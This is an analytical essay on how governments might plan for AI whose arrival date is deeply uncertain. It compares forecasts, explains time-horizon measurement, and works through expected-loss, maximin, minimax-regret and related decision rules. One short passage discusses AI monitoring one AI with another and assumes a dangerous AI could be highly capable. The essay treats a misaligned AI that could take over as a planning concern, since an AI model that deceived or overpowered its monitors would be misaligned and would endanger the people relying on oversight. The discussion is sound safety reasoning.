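# Planning for the worst case or the best estimate when the pace of AI progress is uncertain

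## The planning problem and the forecasts behind it

Planning for advanced AI means deciding what to prepare for, and how much, before anyone knows when it will arrive. An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Informed people's timelines range from a year or two to most of a century.

Suppose a government must set its budget this year, and its advisers think that AI able to upend the economy and the balance of power may come in two years or in twenty. If it comes in two, the money should go to emergency measures, such as securing data centres and training crisis staff. If it comes in twenty, the same money probably does more good in universities and new institutions, which may show no results for a decade. The government can't wait to find out which is right. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's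 *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses remain.

### Three ways to plan

Arguments about this choice often fail to distinguish three policies. Best-estimate planning picks the plan that would do best if a forecaster's best estimate came true. That estimate is a single outcome, usually a median or a mean, that the forecaster gives to summarise a probability distribution. Maximising expected value uses the whole distribution. The planner works out how each plan would do in every scenario, weights each result by the scenario's probability, and picks the plan with the highest total. Planning for the worst plausible case doesn't weight scenarios by probability. The planner identifies the most damaging course of events that there is reason not to rule out, states its limits, and looks for a plan that would still work in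 that case.

Suppose the advisers put the chance of arrival in two years at one in five and the chance of arrival in twenty years at four in five. The best-estimate planner prepares for twenty years and buys no emergency programme. The worst-case planner fears early arrival most, because the country would be least ready for it, and so buys the programme and would do so even if the chance of early arrival were one in fifty. The expected-value planner also needs to know how much harm the programme would prevent. Even if it were useless in the slow scenario, it would be worth buying if it averted a loss of more than five times its price in the fast one.

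So an expected-value planner can end up spending as much as a worst-case planner without accepting the worst-case rule, and many arguments for worst-case planning are really objections to best-estimate planning. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Expected-value reasoning is enough to show that the mayor is clearly wrong.

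Calculating expected value requires probabilities, though, and it is not obvious that anyone has them. Under risk, the planner knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with dice or (nearly) with car insurance. Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921, the planner may be able to list the outcomes, but any probabilities assigned to them are not well founded because there is no record of similar cases. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, on a model of how outcomes arise, or on how to value the outcomes.

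AI timelines look like a case of deep uncertainty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone against. Subjective probabilities can still be useful under these conditions, but a plan that works only under one person's probabilities has a weak foundation.

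### What forecasters expect

A forecast date means little unless the event is defined. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims diverged from human ones). He also reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents automate coding and AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts every few months. The relevant updates are *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the second of which came out on 10 November.

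Two other forecasts pool many opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. It asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI of human breadth, though every forecaster defines it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's definition and its median. Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and its figures here come from its list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

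| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Central estimate | Stated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI, as above | 2026 | Median 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2026 | Peak 2028, median 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, as Lee reports it | AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | April–May 2026 | Median expert 2050 | – |
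| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 | – |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder: a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would sooner dismiss its human researchers than do without AI | November 2026 | "Likely" in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | – |
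| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

Some of this disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. An automated coder is much easier to achieve than a machine that outperforms professionals at most office work for a reasonable price. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Even when the definition is the same, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

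The 2050 date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel expects AGI later than the headline date suggests.

The November revision, the most recent and most alarming forecast, rests mainly on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that around 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these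 figures along with METR's reservations that the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The findings are also hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed several readings.

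Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. After METR's findings, the whole group thought arrival in 2027 was likely. Their simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, the median is February 2027. But under the most aggressive version of that model, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had a probability below 4%. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong, so it seems unwise to rely heavily on its next output. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

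### Why one year is a poor summary

Kokotajlo's curve, in the version Ord reports, rises steeply to a peak in 2028 and then falls slowly over decades. A forecast that names a single year leaves out this shape. AI timelines tend to be right-skewed in this way because a milestone can't arrive before today but has no latest possible date. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that computing power and human research labour grow more slowly in later years of the projection, so a milestone that isn't reached in the next few years may take many more.

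In a symmetric distribution with one peak, the three usual summaries coincide. Here they come apart:

- The mode is the single most likely year, 2028. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so the "most likely year" is one by which he expects the event not to have happened.
- The median is the year that splits the probability in half, 2030. It depends on how much probability lies on each side and is indifferent to how far out the late half stretches.
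- The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability, and the far tail can drag it a long way.

Ord's figures allow a rough calculation of the mean. He divides the curve by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. If each of the first three shares is placed at the middle of its term and the late share averages 2055, the mean is about 2036. If the late share averages 2080 instead, the mean moves to about 2042, but the mode and median don't change. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value.

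A forecaster with one set of beliefs could therefore give a best estimate of 2028, 2030 or about 2036, depending on which summary statistic they prefer. A government that plans on the best estimate would adopt a different plan in each case, even though the underlying beliefs are the same.

A single date is misleading even when it is the median. Ord points out that listeners would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five, but Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Treating arrival in the most likely presidential term as certain would ignore 65% of the probability. Naming a year is also politically risky, because if it passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss the forecaster, and perhaps the whole concern, even if the distribution was sound. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported an illustrative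 scenario as a precise prediction.

### The measurement under many of the forecasts

Several of these forecasts rest partly on one measurement, METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master ordinary benchmarks, and that scores on the harder replacements cannot be compared with scores on the old tests. METR addressed this by measuring every task by how long it takes a human expert. It pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

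The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the first year of data included. METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in the original study that growth since 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

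Those gaps compound over time. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, and one of 89 days by nearly 300. If a model can now do one-hour tasks, its successor two years later would do thirteen-hour tasks on the first fit and tasks of more than seven working weeks on the second. A planner who treats "the METR trend" as a single fact has chosen one of these fits without noticing. The recent fit deserves more weight if something changed in 2024, as results from later models suggest, but it is based on a shorter run of data.

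METR's time-horizon measure is least reliable for the newest models, the ones planners most want to know about. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. This works when the test set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a few lucky successes or odd failures can shift it a lot. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

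Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, forecasters would still have to judge what horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows, and that there may be no finite horizon that does. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This may well have been a good judgement, but it didn't follow from a measurement. If horizons double every four months, the change brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

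### The record so far

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own, and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. METR's findings also surprised specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

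Forecasters have also made the opposite error of predicting faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims, which are the most likely to overshoot. Todd's window has the opposite bias because it covers a period when progress sped up, and any such period makes forecasts of fast progress look better.

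*AI 2027* is more instructive than either tally because its forecasters kept revising their forecasts in public. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By January 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that his group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. In April the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and moved its dates earlier again. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction were keeping the 65% figure high, and that uplift, the speed-up developers get from using AI, was only 17% of the predicted level. By November, METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up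 implied a pace five months ahead of the scenario.

Within the year, the measure that had lagged furthest behind was running ahead, although the two readings come from different methods and the second relies on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. A government that had tied its programme to these medians would have relaxed in January, hurried in April and declared an emergency in November, all in one budget year. A standard correction would not have protected it, because the error kept changing direction. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without the crucial events.

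## Setting the worst plausible case

A government that decides to plan for the worst case still has to choose which case to plan for, because it can always imagine a worse one. AI that upends the economy would be worse if it arrived in six months rather than in two years, and worse still if a hostile state stole it or it arrived during a war. If the government keeps adding such conditions, it soon reaches a catastrophe that no budget could prevent or soften. Every plan does equally badly in that case, so considering it doesn't help the government choose between plans.

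The planner therefore needs a stated bound on which scenarios count. If the bound is a probability, such as 5%, the result depends on how finely the planner divides the cases. The government's advisers put one chance in five on arrival within two years, so the fast case counts. But if an official splits it into ten equally likely variants, according to who builds the AI and who steals it, each variant has only a 2% chance. The plan would then ignore all ten, even though the advisers still think fast arrival is as likely as before.

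The fix is to estimate the total chance of an outcome at least this bad, across all the ways it could happen. That total stays the same however anyone divides those ways into scenarios.

### Does uncertainty favour carrying on?

Some people, such as the economist Tyler Cowen, would rather not single out any case. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what these would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, including AI destroying humanity. He also distrusts the way people arrive at pessimism. He argues that destruction is easy to describe but it is hard to explain how a transformed world would work, so people who reason from a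 blank slate become gloomier the longer they talk.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three versions.

A future isn't improbable just because it is one of many possible futures. Alexander imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If killing everyone is one item on a list of a hundred, its probability seems to be 1%, and a longer list could put it below 0.5%. This repeats the diligent official's mistake, because the items are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

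Cowen might instead mean that new technologies have a good record. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded its parent species and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one. Finally, Cowen might mean that the risk of an unproven danger should be treated as zero. Alexander's counterexample is the early advice that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, which was given before anyone had studied the question.

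I̶n̶ his own positive rule, though, Alexander runs into the problem he diagnosed.

He assigns a 50% probability to any statement he is totally uncertain about. That works for a yes-or-no question, but a planner who is just as uncertain about whether AI will arrive early, late or never would assign one third to each answer.

Alexander also leaves Cowen's best point unanswered. Cowen expects readers to ask whether anyone would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and he replies that there is no "ongoing stasis" option. Americans have lived through a long spell of relative safety and little radical technological change, and he expects that spell to end whatever anyone decides about AI. Holding AI back is then also a gamble, and China might build it first. Going ahead at least offers large benefits in return for the upheaval. On this argument, both options are uncertain, so uncertainty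 alone cannot favour caution.

This is a serious argument against treating a halt to AI as the safe choice, but not against preparing. If upheaval is coming anyway, a government has more reason to secure its data centres and train crisis staff. Cowen also supports work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and has funded some. Alexander seems right on the narrower point that not knowing is no evidence of safety. *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* similarly argues that some risks are unlikely enough to ignore, but that a planner needs a good reason to think a risk is one of them.

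### Three ways to draw the bound

A planner can set the worst case at a percentile of a forecast, such as the date before which the forecaster puts only 10% of the probability. This avoids the slicing problem, since a percentile already adds up all the ways of arriving early. But the worst case then depends on whose forecast the planner uses. Kokotajlo's 10% date is in 2027 and Ord's is in about 2029.

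The tail of a forecast is also the part least tested against experience. A planner who had discarded the most extreme 5% of outcomes from the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model would have excluded the research speed-up that METR later estimated.

Physical and economic limits depend less on anyone's judgement about dates. Training compute, the total computation used to develop a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 16 to 36. Planners whose fast case needs a thousandfold increase must explain where the chips, and the power to run them, would come from. Experiments also take time. If a large training run lasts three months, at most eight can follow one another in two years, however many researchers (human or artificial) design them.

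These limits apply to the inputs to AI, but the planner cares about what AI will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power, a common yardstick for how much AI would need, vary by orders of magnitude. Better algorithms can also substitute for chips, and companies may keep those algorithms secret. So physical limits can rule out the most extreme cases, but they probably can't show that two years is too soon.

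The RAND researchers recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones for which nobody has prepared. Defence planners work this way when they plan for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue from history that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends might take.

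A scenario can specify things that a percentile can't, such as who owns the systems and how much warning the government gets. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether it is plausible. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who design the emissions scenarios that climate modellers use, define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood. They concede that plausibility "is a subjective judgment" and don't assign probabilities, because the available methods require choices that aren't widely agreed on in their field.

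I think it is best to combine the methods.

The planner starts with a demanding scenario, since only a scenario describes something to prepare for. The planner then removes anything that limits on chips, power and experiment time rule out, and checks how much probability several forecasters give to anything as early or as bad. If they all give it a tiny fraction of a per cent, the case for preparing has to depend on the size of the harm, which raises other problems.

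### Fast progress and great harm

The worst plausible case depends on the harm being planned for as well as on how fast AI advances. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that a single forecast date combines: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. In American manufacturing, productivity gains lagged electrification by two to four decades. AI will probably spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the delay could still matter. A system that appears in 2028 and stays inside one company may put few people out of work for years, yet be able to break into hospitals' computers from the start. A labour ministry and a cyber-defence agency therefore have different worst cases, even if both accept the same forecast.

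The worst plausible case also depends on who has the technology. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* bases its framework for American strategy on three questions: whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus for a long period, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Only the first concerns speed. Rapid progress by one careful developer whom nobody can copy might be less dangerous than slower progress that a dozen states can copy.

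The most harmful level of AI ability may also be below the highest. Under the principle of maximal awkwardness, designers plan for the most awkward possibility rather than the most reassuring one. In AI safety, this means assuming that an AI could be extremely capable when it is the source of danger, but not relying on that ability when it is the safeguard, such as when one AI monitors another. An AI that is excellent at attack and mediocre at oversight could do more damage than one that is excellent at both, even though the second represents more progress.

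Slow progress can also be a bad case. Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of a long stagnation, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. Suppose the government declares an emergency in 2027 and nothing happens. Its advisers lose credibility, the crisis staff leave, and ministers ignore the next warning, which may be correct. Universities have also gone without the money spent on the emergency. If AI is easy to copy, a plateau also gives rivals time to catch up, so the balance of power can shift without a breakthrough.

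### A fast case written out

For the government with one chance in five of arrival within two years, a usable fast case fits in a paragraph:

> *Fast case, December 2026. Next review: March 2027.* By the end of 2027, AI does almost all the coding and most of the research at two foreign companies. By December 2028, both companies have systems that outperform human experts at nearly any job done on a computer, including breaking into other computers. The government gets six months' warning. A hostile state steals one of the systems within three months of its completion. Training compute grows no more than sixfold a year, and robots remain too scarce to replace most manual workers.

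The date falls between Kokotajlo's earliest 10% and Ord's. The last sentence sets limits so that nobody can later enlarge the case to justify a larger budget. Because the warning time is six months, measures that take longer than that to work must start before any warning comes. The case names the holders because this government cannot order foreign companies to stop and would have to negotiate with them or their home state.

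The one-in-five chance is for arrival by the end of 2028. The whole scenario, including the two companies and the theft, is much less likely because each added detail could turn out differently. The government also needs an equally detailed slow case, in which there is no upheaval by 2036, the public has stopped listening, and a rival has caught up by copying.

### How a high-end case becomes the forecast

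*AI 2027* is the best-known fast case of this kind. It follows a single course of events in enough detail for a planner to ask what a government would do at each point. Sarma and colleagues call it a scenario exercise. It depicted roughly the course its forecasters thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Many readers took 2027 as the date the group expected, which was partly understandable because Kokotajlo's own median had once been close to that year.

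Part of the gap comes from how such stories are written. A writer who always chooses the most plausible next step never chooses a surprise, and surprises such as a war or a chip shortage probably delay AI more often than they speed it up. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening on schedule, all ten do so only about 11% of the time. If the predicted events don't happen in 2027, that would therefore count against anyone who forecast that year, but it would not show that governments were wrong to prepare for them.

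Climate science has had a longer dispute of the same kind. RCP8.5 is an emissions scenario from 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that it was at about the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios then available, which assumed no further climate policy. Those scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures, so the percentile didn't mean that emissions had a 10% chance of being at least that high. This caveat was lost when climate scientists used the scenario that energy modellers had built. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writers widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

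In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi tested the scenario against a physical limit by questioning whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*. He contrasted the claim that business as usual would probably bring only 3°C of warming with the 3–5°C typically cited from earlier projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive.

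Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 itself, arguing that it tracked cumulative emissions well. When critics answered that lower scenarios fitted better, the three maintained in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020) that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading". But a good fit to past emissions is weak support for RCP8.5's projections for the end of the century, because the scenarios diverge most in the later decades.

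The label mattered more than Schmidt suggested, because mistaking the high-end case for the default exaggerates both the original danger and the progress against it. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the average baseline led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and that a new scenario in line with current policies leads to 2.8°C. By that measure, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C, but the reduction would appear to be 1.7°C if measured from RCP8.5.

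In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hausfather called the complaint about "business as usual" "a reasonable criticism" but said scenarios ought to change because the world has changed in fifteen years. Retiring the scenario does not rule out severe warming. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of 4°C or more at about 2% even under current policies, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

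Planners who use a fast AI case have much less time to correct it than climate planners do. In the previous round of climate modelling, the work took from 2015 to 2020, from the energy modellers' scenarios to the final climate runs, and by then several of the projected years had already passed. A two-year AI scenario would be out of date long before such a process finished, which is why the government's fast case has a date and a review three months later.

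## Choosing a decision rule, with a worked example

Once the government has written out its fast and slow cases, it still has to choose between plans that do well in different futures. A decision rule selects one plan based on how well each plan does in each future. Several rules that look sensible select different plans from the same results, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the forecast.

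### Three plans and three futures

Suppose AI progress will be fast, middling or slow, and the government has three options. It can wait. It can prepare for middling progress by training staff, protecting the most important data centres and building institutions at an ordinary pace. Or it can prepare for fast progress with a full emergency programme. The figures in the table are illustrative total losses, combining the harm from AI with the cost of preparing, in units of perhaps a billion pounds.

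| Plan (illustrative losses) | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Prepare for the middle case | 70 | 10 | 8 |
| Prepare for the fast case | 50 | 30 | 30 |

AI does no harm in the slow column, so the 8 and the 30 there are the cost of unneeded preparations. The fast-case plan does worse than the middle plan under middling progress because the emergency programme is expensive and takes staff away from slower work that would have helped.

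Sometimes no rule is necessary. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists that planners should discard any plan that another dominates. That doesn't help here, because each of the three plans is the best one in some column. (A staged plan, which starts small and grows if warning signs appear, would add a fourth row.)

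### What each rule chooses

The most familiar rule minimises expected loss. If L(a, s) is the loss from plan a in future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future, the planner picks the plan with the smallest value of:

E(a) = Σ p(s) × L(a, s), summed over all futures s

Suppose the advisers give fast progress a 10% chance, middling progress 40% and slow progress 50%. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 26. It is 15 for the middle plan and 32 for the fast-case plan, so the government should prepare for the middle case. The answer is the same if fast progress has the one-in-five chance used earlier and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion.

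A best-estimate planner, who plans for the most likely future, would instead wait, because slow progress is the most likely and waiting is the best plan if progress is slow. But waiting has an expected loss 11 units higher than the middle plan's. It becomes the best choice only when the chance of slow progress exceeds about 79%, because the middle plan's loss is 30 units lower in either of the other futures and only 8 units higher in the slow one.

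Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a book of 1950, ignores the probabilities. The planner finds the worst result of each plan and picks the plan whose worst result is least bad. With losses, that means the smallest value of:

M(a) = the largest L(a, s) over all futures s

The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 70 for the middle plan and 50 for the fast-case plan, so maximin picks the fast-case plan.

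Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected to this pessimism and suggested comparing each plan with the best that anyone could have done in the same future. The difference is the plan's regret, which here is only a subtraction and has nothing to do with how anyone feels:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any listed plan achieves in s

Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest losses in the three columns are 50, 10 and 0, which gives these regrets:

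| Plan | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Prepare for the middle case | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Prepare for the fast case | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Minimax regret picks the middle plan. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but the two agree only in special cases. In this example, fast progress causes a loss of at least 50 units whatever the government does. Maximin counts that unavoidable loss, so the fast column determines its choice. Minimax regret subtracts it, leaving the 20 units that the middle plan could have saved.

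Minimax regret also favours mixtures. Manski describes a planner who can split a population between two treatments. A planner using minimax regret does so to limit the damage from being wrong in either direction, whereas one using maximin still gives everyone the same treatment. If the government could split its effort in the same way, putting five-sevenths into the middle plan and two-sevenths into the fast-case plan would cut the largest regret from 20 to about 14. That assumes two-sevenths of an emergency programme does two-sevenths of the good, which may not be true if the programme needs a minimum size to work at all.

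Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a compromise in 1951 for cases in which the evidence is too thin to support probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes his rule as a weighted average of a plan's best and worst results. With w as the weight on the worst result, the planner picks the plan with the smallest value of:

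H(a) = w × worst loss + (1 − w) × best loss

Waiting scores 100w, the middle plan 8 + 62w, and the fast-case plan 30 + 20w. A planner should therefore wait if w is below about 0.21, prepare for the middle case if it is between 0.21 and about 0.52, and prepare for the fast case if it is higher. At w = 1 the rule becomes maximin. Choosing w is difficult because it expresses the planner's attitude rather than any fact about AI. Two officials who set it at 0.4 and 0.6 would choose different plans, and evidence could not settle their disagreement over w.

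In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found a way to use probabilities without settling on one set of them. The paper begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People are typically indifferent between betting on black and betting on red, but they would rather bet on either colour from the first urn than from the second. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because if black is less likely than one half there, red must be more likely.

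Their explanation is that people consider a whole set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by the least favourable one. If C is the set of probability distributions that the planner takes seriously, the rule for losses is to pick the smallest value of:

G(a) = the largest expected loss of a under any distribution in C

The rule therefore ranges from ordinary expected loss, when C contains one distribution, to maximin, when C contains all of them. The government might build C from published forecasts. Ord's forecast gives roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029, and Kokotajlo's gives a 27% chance of his own milestone by 2028. If the government uses 10–27% as the range for the probability of fast progress and keeps the odds of middling to slow progress at 4:5, the worst expected losses are about 40 for waiting, 25 for the middle plan and 35 for the fast-case plan,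 so it picks the middle plan. But in November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If the government also adds 65% to the set, the losses become 71, 49 and 43, so it picks the fast-case plan.

The rule therefore depends heavily on the most alarming forecast the planner includes, even when every other forecaster disagrees. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a stricter comparison, in which one plan beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The middle plan passes this test across the range from 10% to 27%. Across the wider range, neither preparation plan beats the other at every probability, so the government would know its choice depends on which forecaster it believes.

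### When high stakes favour the fast-case plan

The expected-loss rule can also choose the fast-case plan, and it is possible to calculate how likely fast progress would have to be. Keep middling and slow progress at odds of 4:5. Compared with the middle plan, the fast-case plan then saves 20 units if progress is fast and costs about 21.1 units more, on average, if it isn't. The two plans have equal expected losses when the probability of fast progress is:

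21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 20) ≈ 51%

The government should choose the fast-case plan only if it thinks fast progress is more likely than that. At the advisers' estimate of 10%, the emergency programme looks like a poor use of money.

If every loss in the fast column is ten times larger, the three plans lose 1,000, 700 and 500. The fast-case plan then loses 200 units less than the middle plan, instead of 20, and the threshold falls to 21.1 ÷ 221.1, or about 9.5%. With the advisers' original probabilities, the expected losses are 116 for waiting, 78 for the middle plan and 77 for the fast-case plan. The government should now prepare for the fast case, even though it still thinks fast progress is the least likely outcome. Minimax regret also now selects the fast-case plan, because the middle plan's largest regret rises from 20 to 200 while the fast-case plan's stays at 30.

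High stakes can therefore justify preparing for the fast case even under an expected-value rule. Someone who argues for an emergency programme with only a 10% chance of being needed may be using maximin, or may think that the losses are large. One way to tell which is to ask what probability would change their mind. With the larger stakes, an expected-loss planner would return to the middle plan if the chance of fast progress fell to 5%, while a maximin planner would keep the emergency programme however small that chance became.

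A larger catastrophe does not by itself move the threshold, however. Suppose fast progress would add 900 units of damage that no plan could prevent, so that the column read 1,000, 970 and 950. Losses would be high under every plan, but the fast-case plan would again save only 20 units more than the middle plan, and the threshold would go back to 51%. A campaigner for emergency preparation therefore has to show both that the danger is great and that the preparation works. The second requirement is easy to forget when the danger is human extinction, even if the proposed measure is small, such as a crisis office with forty staff. The calculation also assumes that the planner can put a figure on the losses, which is harder if they have no clear upper limit.

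### The case against maximin

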